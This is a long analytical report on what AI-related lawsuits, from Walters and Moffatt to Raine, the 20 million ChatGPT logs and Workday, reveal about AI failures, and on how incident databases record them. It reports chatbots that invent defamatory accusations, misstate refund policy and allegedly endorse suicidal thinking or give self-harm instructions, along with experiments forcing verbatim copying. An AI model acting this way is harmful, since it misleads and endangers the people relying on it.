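Occasionally a company admits a failure, and the admission is then much better evidence than the settlement. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. A senior Meta executive publicly apologised and said that the company's first fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The parties settled that August, but the settlement added almost nothing to what outsiders already knew about the chatbot from the apology.

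### OpenAI's win over an invented accusation

A company can also win a case in which its system plainly failed. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up a different suit, which accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost.

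Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, for several reasons, each sufficient by itself:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI described its efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently.
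- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

None of these reasons casts doubt on whether the system failed. The case has one of the clearest examples of a bad output in this section, because the transcript exists and nobody claimed that the accusation was true. A researcher would therefore be wrong to record the defendant's win as evidence that the system worked.

The case is also a rare example of a near miss that reached court. Riehl never published the accusation, but defamation law sometimes lets a plaintiff seek damages without proving a loss.

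Cason's first reason implies that the more prominently a company warns that its chatbot makes things up, the harder it is to win a defamation case against the company. Warnings could therefore reduce the number of suits even if the chatbot keeps inventing accusations at the same rate.

### A tribunal award of C$650.88

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

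Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and an Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The decision in *Moffatt* is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of why it wrote it, because Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline may have been using a much simpler program with an out-of-date script. Safety researchers therefore can't be sure that the case involves a language model, although people often cite it as an example of AI "hallucination".

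Rulings on such small losses are also unusual. Moffatt had turned down a C$200 coupon, and the tribunal's fees came to C$125. More tribunals of this kind would make more small failures public, and the number of published decisions would rise even if companies' chatbots were improving.

### A jury verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

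On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, though an appeals court can still reduce or cancel an award after such a ruling.

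After hearing both sides' experts and seeing data from the car, the jurors concluded that the car had a defect, that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately, and that both contributed to the crash. Their verdict is far stronger evidence than a complaint or a settlement, but it is less clear what failed. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have operated on that kind of road, that it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that Tesla had oversold it. Jurors fill in a form with answers and amounts but no reasons, so nobody can tell which argument persuaded them.

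The 33% is the share of the blame that the jury assigned to Tesla for one crash. It doesn't mean that Autopilot causes a third of the crashes that happen while drivers are using it, and it doesn't measure failures per mile.

Tesla's earlier record shows how misleading a short run of verdicts can be. It won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, then settled a third California case, over the death of the Apple engineer Walter Huang, just before trial in 2024. Tesla had tried two cases it could win and paid to avoid another, so the 2023 verdicts were poor evidence that juries saw little wrong with Autopilot. Before the *Benavides* trial, it rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. If it expected a defeat to cost $243 million, refusing made sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%, though it may have expected a much smaller award or hoped the plaintiffs would accept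 less.

### Bellwether trials

When thousands of people bring similar suits, a court can't try them all. It may instead hold bellwether trials, in which juries decide a few of the cases. Each verdict binds only the parties to that case, but it helps both sides estimate how the remaining cases might go and what those claims are worth.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first such case over social media addiction. The plaintiff, whom court papers call K.G.M., had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. The jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta paying 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*,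 2026). The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), so they probably found it a close case.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies planned to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

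The verdict matters for chatbots because lawyers suing OpenAI similarly argue that the company designed its product to make people dependent on it. Rachel Lanier, who represented K.G.M. at trial, is also one of the lawyers on the petition to coordinate the suits against OpenAI.

K.G.M.'s case was one of nearly 3,000 in the Los Angeles proceeding. Courts usually narrow thousands of cases to a handful for trial in stages. In suits over the addiction drug Suboxone, the court set up one pool of plaintiffs whose medical records the parties would collect, a second for core discovery and a third from which to choose trials (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *Second Amended Case Management Order No. 15*). In the separate federal litigation over social media, the judge provisionally adopted the plaintiffs' proposed eligibility criteria for trial selection and invited the defendants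 to suggest others (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 10 Pretrial Schedule and Bellwether Selection*, 2024).

Judges fill some pools with cases chosen at random. More often, each side nominates cases it expects to win. The judge may let each side strike some of the other's choices, or may look for cases that seem typical. Even then, a plaintiff can drop out or a defendant can settle before trial.

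An invented example shows how selecting and settling cases can change the results. Suppose plaintiffs would win 30% of 3,000 cases if juries heard them all. A random pool of 20 would contain about six cases that the plaintiffs would win. If each side instead correctly picks ten cases it would win, plaintiffs would win ten of the 20, or 50%. The company then settles eight of those ten. Juries hear the remaining 12 cases and plaintiffs win two, or 17%, even though they would still win 30% of all 3,000.

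Random selection would remove that problem, but there would still be too few trials to reliably estimate how often plaintiffs would win. If plaintiffs would win only 37% of all cases, they would still win three randomly chosen trials in a row about one time in 20. Even a perfect sample of the 3,000 would represent only people who sued, who are unusual among users of Instagram and YouTube.

The cases also differ from one another. When a lawyer for the next two plaintiffs asked Kuhl to combine their trials, a lawyer for Meta objected that the two were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Meta had tactical reasons to say this, but if it is right, one plaintiff's verdict is a poor guide even to the next plaintiff's. Kuhl scheduled a second trial for October 2026 and a further round for 16 March 2027, which will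 cover the three cases left in the first discovery pool, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

### The cases against OpenAI

The main group of private suits against OpenAI could eventually produce bellwether verdicts too. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court combined 12 cases from several California counties into one proceeding, number 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

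Seven of the plaintiffs had asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported them. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which had brought one of the other cases, opposed it. Murphy's order paused all 12 suits and blocked further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. The Raine case, filed in August 2025, therefore had to wait alongside suits only a few weeks old.

By August the proceeding had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These decisions concern how the litigation is organised and include no findings about ChatGPT. In October, Tech Justice Law expected its four newest suits to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

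The first trial's findings may be narrower than the publicity around it will suggest. According to the original petition, its cases involve the same version of ChatGPT. A well-chosen trial could therefore produce findings about a design common to all the plaintiffs' cases. Those findings would concern GPT-4o, which stopped being ChatGPT's default model well before the new judge appointed the lawyers.

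Outside the proceeding, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Seeborg decided only that the overlapping state cases would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI lost the motion, but the ruling does not establish what ChatGPT told the man. Moen found no rulings by 25 October in any state attorney general's suit against OpenAI.

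### Outcomes that depend on the law

Many of these cases are decided on questions that have little to do with what the system did, such as whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless. The doctrine generally doesn't cover services or ideas. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) discusses whether ChatGPT is a product.

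In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Her order gives lawyers a good reason to complain about missing features instead of particular sentences. Future complaints may therefore describe chatbot harms as design failures even when the chatbot's words caused them, and a researcher sorting the complaints by cause would overcount design failures.

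Conway also considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties settled before a court could decide the question on full evidence. If a higher court decides that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, many suits could fail regardless of what the chatbots wrote.

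A company can also argue that it owed the victim no duty. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 Florida State University shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees, the case could end without a finding on whether ChatGPT encouraged the attacker.

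Federal statutes can also decide a case. In 2025 a judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in a suit over software that UnitedHealth allegedly used to cut off care for elderly patients, because the law governing Medicare overrides many state-law claims. He allowed two contract claims to continue. Neither decision required him to know how often the software was wrong. Meta and Google relied on another statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Kuhl rejected that defence. The defence fits chatbots even less well, because the company's own system writes the answers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, argues that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies did.

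The state suits against OpenAI may soon show how much outcomes depend on the law. The eight overlapping complaints of 14 October and Florida's similar suit are before nine state courts, and ChatGPT's behaviour is the same in all of them. If OpenAI wins in Iowa and loses in Montana, the two states' laws, judges or juries will explain the difference.

| Ending | Example | What it establishes about the system | What it leaves open |
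|---|---|---|---|
| Judge refuses to dismiss | *Garcia*, May 2025 | Nothing, since the judge assumes the allegations are true | Whether the events happened as alleged |
| Settlement | *Garcia* and other families, 2026 | Nothing directly; a payment makes a failure somewhat more likely | What happened, what the company knew and usually what it paid |
| Bankruptcy | Character Technologies, October 2026 | Nothing | Whether its chatbot was worse than its rivals' |
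| Dismissal on a point of law | Most claims against UnitedHealth, 2025 | Nothing | Whether the system failed |
| Defence win without a trial | *Walters*, May 2025 | ChatGPT invented an accusation | How often it does so |
| Small-claims award | *Moffatt*, February 2024 | The chatbot gave a wrong answer | Why, and whether it used a language model |
| Jury verdict | *Benavides*, August 2025 | A defect and poor warnings contributed to one crash | Which flaw persuaded the jury, and the failure rate |
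| Bellwether verdict | K.G.M., March 2026 | Two companies' negligence harmed one user | How many other users it harmed |

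## What lawsuits reveal about a failure, and what they keep hidden

The outcome of a case may show little about an AI system, but the parties sometimes collect better evidence along the way than outside researchers could get. Benchmarks test models on prompts that researchers wrote, surveys depend on what users remember, and reporters can publish only what they can find out. Discovery, by contrast, can reach complete conversations, vehicle data, internal tests and staff warnings to management. Each side's experts also look for mistakes in the other's analysis.

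Within three days of the *Benavides* trial over Tesla's Autopilot, jurors heard from an emergency worker and a highway patrol officer who had been at the scene, a statistician, and a Tesla engineer whose testimony the lawyers had recorded earlier, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

### The message counts in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. Their complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, includes figures from OpenAI's moderation system. Raine allegedly mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50%, including 23 above 90%.

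None of these figures is a count of failures. When ChatGPT mentioned suicide, it may have been encouraging Raine or urging him to call a crisis line. The flags are also uncertain. If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, between about 100 and 260 of the 377 flagged messages concerned self-harm, but such scores are often badly calibrated. The flags are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known, though they don't show that any employee saw the messages.

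The complaint also quotes some of ChatGPT's most alarming replies. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's answer to the suit, which said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading" of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

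Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI's number is as selective as the family's quotations, because it doesn't show whether the referrals came when Raine was in most danger, or what else was in those replies. The argument about his earlier history concerns what caused his death, and a harmful answer would be a failure even if he would have died without it.

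Clinicians could judge the answers by reading the whole transcript, ideally without knowing which side had hired them. The public can't read the whole transcripts because OpenAI filed them under seal.

The family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Raine's death (Ostrovsky, 2025). According to *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amended complaint, the evidence comes from OpenAI's policy documents. This evidence may be more useful to safety researchers than Raine's messages, because a policy applies to every user. But a change in policy doesn't prove that ChatGPT's answers got worse, and researchers would have to compare its answers before and after the change to find out.

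### The crash data in the Tesla case

After a crash, a Tesla sends the company some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on, as the engineer Philip Koopman explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). In the *Benavides* crash, the car combined sensor video and other data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla's server within about three minutes and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025).

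The police and the plaintiffs spent years trying to get that data. The plaintiffs recovered a chip from the car and hired a self-described hacker, who found the data on it, according to The Spokesman-Review. At the trial, Tesla acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along. Electrek, citing the trial transcript, accuses Tesla of deliberate deception. The deletion of the car's own copy doesn't prove deception by itself, because it happened automatically after the upload.

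According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the data and video showed Autopilot detecting the parked SUV but failing to warn the driver. If they are right, an engineer would fix the problem differently than if Autopilot had not detected the SUV at all. A table of crash statistics would not distinguish these two failures.

An engineer testified at the trial that Tesla kept no crash records for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, until March 2018, Burnett reports in *Tesla did not keep early Autopilot crash data, engineer admits*. By then Autopilot had been available for about three years, according to Futurism. A court order cannot produce a crash count for those years because nobody kept one.

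### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The evidence in *Raine* and *Benavides* mostly concerns one person or one crash. Discovery occasionally produces a sample of a system's ordinary use, which is much more helpful for estimating a failure rate. The best example comes from copyright suits in New York by The New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI. The publishers allege, among other things, that ChatGPT copies their articles in its answers, a kind of failure that researchers can count.

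The publishers requested relevant conversations in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily search its logs because it compresses old conversations, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI said publicly that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and that the order did not affect its business, education or developer customers. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that the publishers had chosen nearly 20 million conversations from a list it gave them. Both descriptions can be true if the publishers chose at random. The list contained only limited details, such as dates, so the publishers could not have picked conversations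 for their contents.

But the sample has gaps. It can't include conversations that OpenAI had already deleted, such as those its users had asked it to erase. News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, alleges that OpenAI lost more than a million of the chosen conversations through continuing deletions and replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after a "processing error". The publishers put the total at about 10% of the 20 million conversations in the sample, which looks rounded up, since 731,402 is only 3.7%. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

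OpenAI accused the publishers of using their sanctions motion to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The motion was still pending in September, when both sides asked for summary judgment, according to PPC Land. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not decided the summary judgment motions by 2 November.

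OpenAI also objected to handing over the full sample of 20 million conversations. It offered to search for and produce only those related to the publishers' articles, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all of them after removing details that could identify users. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

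The first version OpenAI delivered had more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a more readable version a week before the main period of discovery ended. A protective order still restricts access, so the public sees only the figures and examples in the parties' unsealed filings.

### What the sample can show about failure rates

OpenAI's expert found 24 conversations in the sample that reproduced the publishers' articles word for word, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). That is 0.00012% of the sample, or about one in 830,000. If the sample is random, chance alone makes the count uncertain by less than a factor of two, because samples of this size would probably average between 15 and 36 such conversations.

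The percentage depends heavily on which conversations the expert counts as exposures. Before they had the logs, the publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their requests.

| Conversations counted | Number | Share with word-for-word copying |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Relevant conversations, high estimate | 1,200 | 2% |
| Relevant conversations, low estimate | 200 | 12% |

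OpenAI's brief uses the smallest of these percentages, which is the right one for how often an average conversation contains a copied article. Either 2% or 12% would be closer for conversations in which people use ChatGPT to discuss the news, though both depend on the publishers' rough estimate.

The missing conversations could matter too, but probably less than the publishers suggest. Suppose OpenAI replaced 2 million of the 20 million, all 24 cases were among the other 18 million, and the missing conversations contained copying at ten times the rate of the rest. The original sample would then have had about 51 cases instead of 24, which is still a tiny rate. The conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew the sample are a bigger uncertainty, because there are billions of them.

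Both sides also ran experiments. OpenAI's expert asked questions about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. The expert then tried to force copying with more than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles, and on average extracted 2.3% of the text. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. Safety researchers need both the experiments, which show what the models can do when someone tries to make them copy, and the logs, which show what they did for ordinary users.

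The New York Times' original complaint included striking examples of copied articles. OpenAI later asked the court for the prompts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). An example that took one attempt to produce would be much more worrying than one that took 10,000.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations from before it added a filter to block copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing the two sets might show whether the filter works, but OpenAI says the older conversations are unrepresentative.

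Researchers could also use a sample of this size to answer safety questions unrelated to copyright. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 contained signs of suicidal thinking, the share that OpenAI estimated for messages in 2025. The sample would then hold about 10,000 such conversations. If ChatGPT answered one in 100 of them badly, clinicians who read them all would find about 100 bad answers, enough to estimate the failure rate fairly precisely. They still couldn't find out who came to harm, because OpenAI removed the users' identities. The sample also ends in November 2024, five months before Raine died, so they couldn't use it to assess later models.

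### Suits in which the claim concerns a rate

Discrimination suits can produce a failure rate more directly, because the plaintiffs may need one to win. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, according to HR Dive. He and four other applicants over 40 allege that the tools discriminate by age. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the main question is whether the tools have a "disparate impact" on applicants over 40. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

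In a hypothetical example, a tool gives a low grade to 30% of applicants over 40 and to 20% of equally qualified younger ones. If it grades 10 million older applicants, it gives them a million more low grades than it would at the younger group's rate. A court that gets data on everyone who applied can estimate this excess, even though nobody could say which million people lost out and most of them never complained.

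In 2025 the court allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software makes no recommendations about candidates. The judge rejected that argument because Workday's website and its answers in discovery suggested that the tools grade people as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

Workday has said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the relevant period, according to *Court Grants Conditional Certification in AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday*. That shows how many people the tools could have affected, but it can't be the denominator of a failure rate because it leaves out successful applications. Calculating that rate would also require knowing applicants' ages and qualifications and separating the software's recommendations from employers'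 own decisions.

The case was still in discovery in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. It could end before anyone publishes a rate. In January Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view in other cases. If the judge agrees, the age claim could fail regardless of the data.

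### What hospitals and police departments learn from lawsuits

Companies can learn from suits against them even when the public can't. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines a small group of police departments that regularly reviewed the suits against them. The suits contained allegations that had not reached the departments through civilian complaints or officers' own reports. The files from closed cases sometimes included details that internal investigators had missed.

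Schwartz also found that the information from lawsuits was incomplete. Many people mistreated by the police never sue, suits can take years to finish, and a settlement may reflect the cost of a trial more than what an officer did. The departments that learned the most combined lawsuits with complaints, use-of-force reports and other records. Those departments were unusual; in an earlier study, Schwartz found that many others paid little attention to the suits against them and often left the information with the lawyers who defended the cases.

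For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz surveyed and interviewed hospital staff who worked on risk and patient safety. The staff used malpractice claims, along with other sources, to find dangerous procedures and to train doctors. An AI company could likewise use lawsuits to find kinds of failure that its monitoring misses. But Schwartz relied largely on the staff's accounts of their own work, and they may have described it favourably.

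### Protective orders, redactions and settlements

Much of the evidence in a lawsuit stays with the parties. Under federal rules, a judge who sees good cause can issue a protective order limiting who may read discovery material and how they may use it. These orders typically let lawyers and experts use confidential documents only for that case, and often require them to return or destroy the documents afterward. An expert who finds a dangerous flaw in a model may therefore be unable to publish the finding.

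Courts usually require a stronger reason to hide documents once the parties have filed them, but they still allow many redactions. OpenAI's summary judgment brief redacts the finding in a sentence about traffic to the New York Times' website. The publishers allege copying at five stages, and PPC Land notes that their public brief redacts the whole description of one stage. Their sanctions motion reveals that OpenAI tested its models for copied text in an internal project called Giraffe, but the results are redacted.

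Each side chose which numbers to highlight and asked the court to hide others, so the public version is a selected sample of the evidence. OpenAI had good reason to publish the figure of 0.00012% and little reason to publish an internal test that went badly, though it may have no such test.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The people in the 20 million conversations are not parties to the case, and removing their names may not protect them. In its objection to the order, OpenAI cited AOL's 2006 release of search records from 650,000 users. AOL had removed the names, but New York Times reporters still identified one of the users. Protecting trade secrets is another good reason for secrecy, though companies can also use that label to hide embarrassing documents.

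A confidential settlement may forbid the plaintiff to discuss the evidence, so the next family to sue may have to request the same documents again. Unlike the company's lawyers, the new family's lawyers may not know about the earlier case.

### Whether liability discourages companies from keeping records

The risk of being sued may also affect what companies write down. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute records of their own failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, written eight years after he started work on the database, McGregor (2026) said this had not happened as he had hoped and blamed the threat of liability. A detailed account of what went wrong and why would help engineers prevent a repeat, but it would also help a plaintiff's lawyer, which McGregor calls "a perverse incentive structure".

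McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. US law generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company might therefore have to disclose that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but could keep its lawyers' analysis of the cause private. The publishers' motion describes a similar conflict, in which OpenAI listed one item as privileged because somebody had prepared it at the direction of its outside lawyers. McGregor's plan might make products safer, but it would also limit what outsiders can learn about incidents.

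The evidence that liability keeps companies quiet about failures is mostly indirect. They could also stay quiet to protect their reputations, or because reporting takes work and brings them no benefit. McGregor acknowledges that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

Liability can also encourage companies to test and document. A company accused of negligence needs to show that it took reasonable care, which is hard without records. OpenAI won the defamation suit over ChatGPT's invented embezzlement accusation partly because it could describe its work to reduce such errors. In Tesla's case, by contrast, a jury heard about the company's early lack of crash records. Schwartz similarly found that many hospitals had become more open about errors while still facing malpractice suits.

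Whether liability leads a company to keep more records or fewer probably depends on the kind of record. The company's lawyers will want to keep the results of a test that a model passed, because they help in court, while an engineer's email warning that the model is dangerous helps the other side. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit, and can tell a jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable. They have much less power over a company that never wrote anything down. Liability may therefore produce plenty of documents about precautions and fewer candid ones about failures, though nobody has measured this for AI companies.

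### The EU's new disclosure rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to make it easier for injured people to get evidence from companies. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

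Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for relevant evidence from the claimant.

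A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. Another rule could matter more for AI. When technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can have the court presume it by showing that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

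Suppose a family shows that a chatbot plausibly contributed to a relative's injury, and the company refuses a court order to hand over its safety tests. The court would presume the chatbot was defective, and the family might win without anyone outside the company seeing the tests. Such a judgment wouldn't prove that the model failed, because the company might have lost for withholding the evidence. Under this rule, European plaintiffs may start winning more often even if AI systems are no more dangerous than before.

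The disclosure duty gives companies less to gain from hiding records, but it covers only evidence they have, so some may still prefer not to create it. The rule about mandatory safety requirements partly addresses this. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its own operation. In that case, the missing records would count against the company.

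The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help an applicant like Mobley or an airline passenger whom a chatbot misled about a refund. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, but they don't have to publish the evidence that companies disclose.

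## How lawsuits enter incident databases and change what is reported

Researchers comparing many AI failures often use incident databases instead of court files. The two best-known hand-edited databases draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Reporters may first hear about a harm when somebody sues over it, so lawsuits affect which events the databases include and when they add them.

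### One lawsuit's path into the AI Incident Database

Sewell Setzer III died on 28 February 2024. The earliest sources attached to his record in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 826*, are the complaint his mother, Megan Garcia, filed against Character Technologies that October and news stories about her suit. If she had not sued, the database might never have included his death.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe how a lawsuit becomes a record:

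1. Someone submits a source, such as a news story or a court filing, with its full text and publication date. The database calls each source a *report*.
2. An editor checks that the report describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.
3. The editor searches for an existing record of the event. If there is one, the new report joins it. If not, the editor creates an *incident* with its own number.
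4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags the companies, systems and victims involved.

The second step excludes most failures, because a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually not an incident, even if the flaw behind it is serious.

The guide's governing principle is that the database records allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". When editors record whether a chatbot contributed to a death, they often have to rely on the plaintiff's complaint. The title of Setzer's record therefore uses the words "Allegedly Influenced" to describe the chatbot's role.

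When they can, editors date an incident by the event, not the lawsuit. Setzer's record is dated to his death, nearly eight months before his mother sued. An editor added a record of Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued OpenAI and gave it a date four months earlier, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025).

Editors record the later stages of a case less systematically, and notes about them are optional. An editor added the January 2026 settlement to the notes on Setzer's record, but the notes omit Judge Conway's May 2025 ruling, which let most of Garcia's claims proceed. If a defendant settles without admitting wrongdoing, editors continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged. They state it as fact only if a court or regulator formally finds a violation.

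If a judge dismisses a suit, the incident can stay in the database and in the yearly total, with or without a note about the dismissal. This is reasonable when the judge dismissed the case on a point of law, because the AI system may still have failed. When later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the record or remove it from the incident collection.

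### Reports, incidents and events

By August 2026, Setzer's incident had 38 reports. One copy of the database listed eight reports for Raine's incident and one for that of a 23-year-old Texan who died in July 2025. Each incident concerns one death, so a researcher who counted reports would mostly be measuring press coverage.

Counting incidents avoids that problem, because another news story or lawsuit about the same event doesn't add a new incident. All 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting should therefore belong to one incident. A suit over a different victim can still get its own record. For example, the AI Incident Database has a separate incident for a 17-year-old who allegedly deteriorated after using Character.AI, with a cross-reference to Setzer's.

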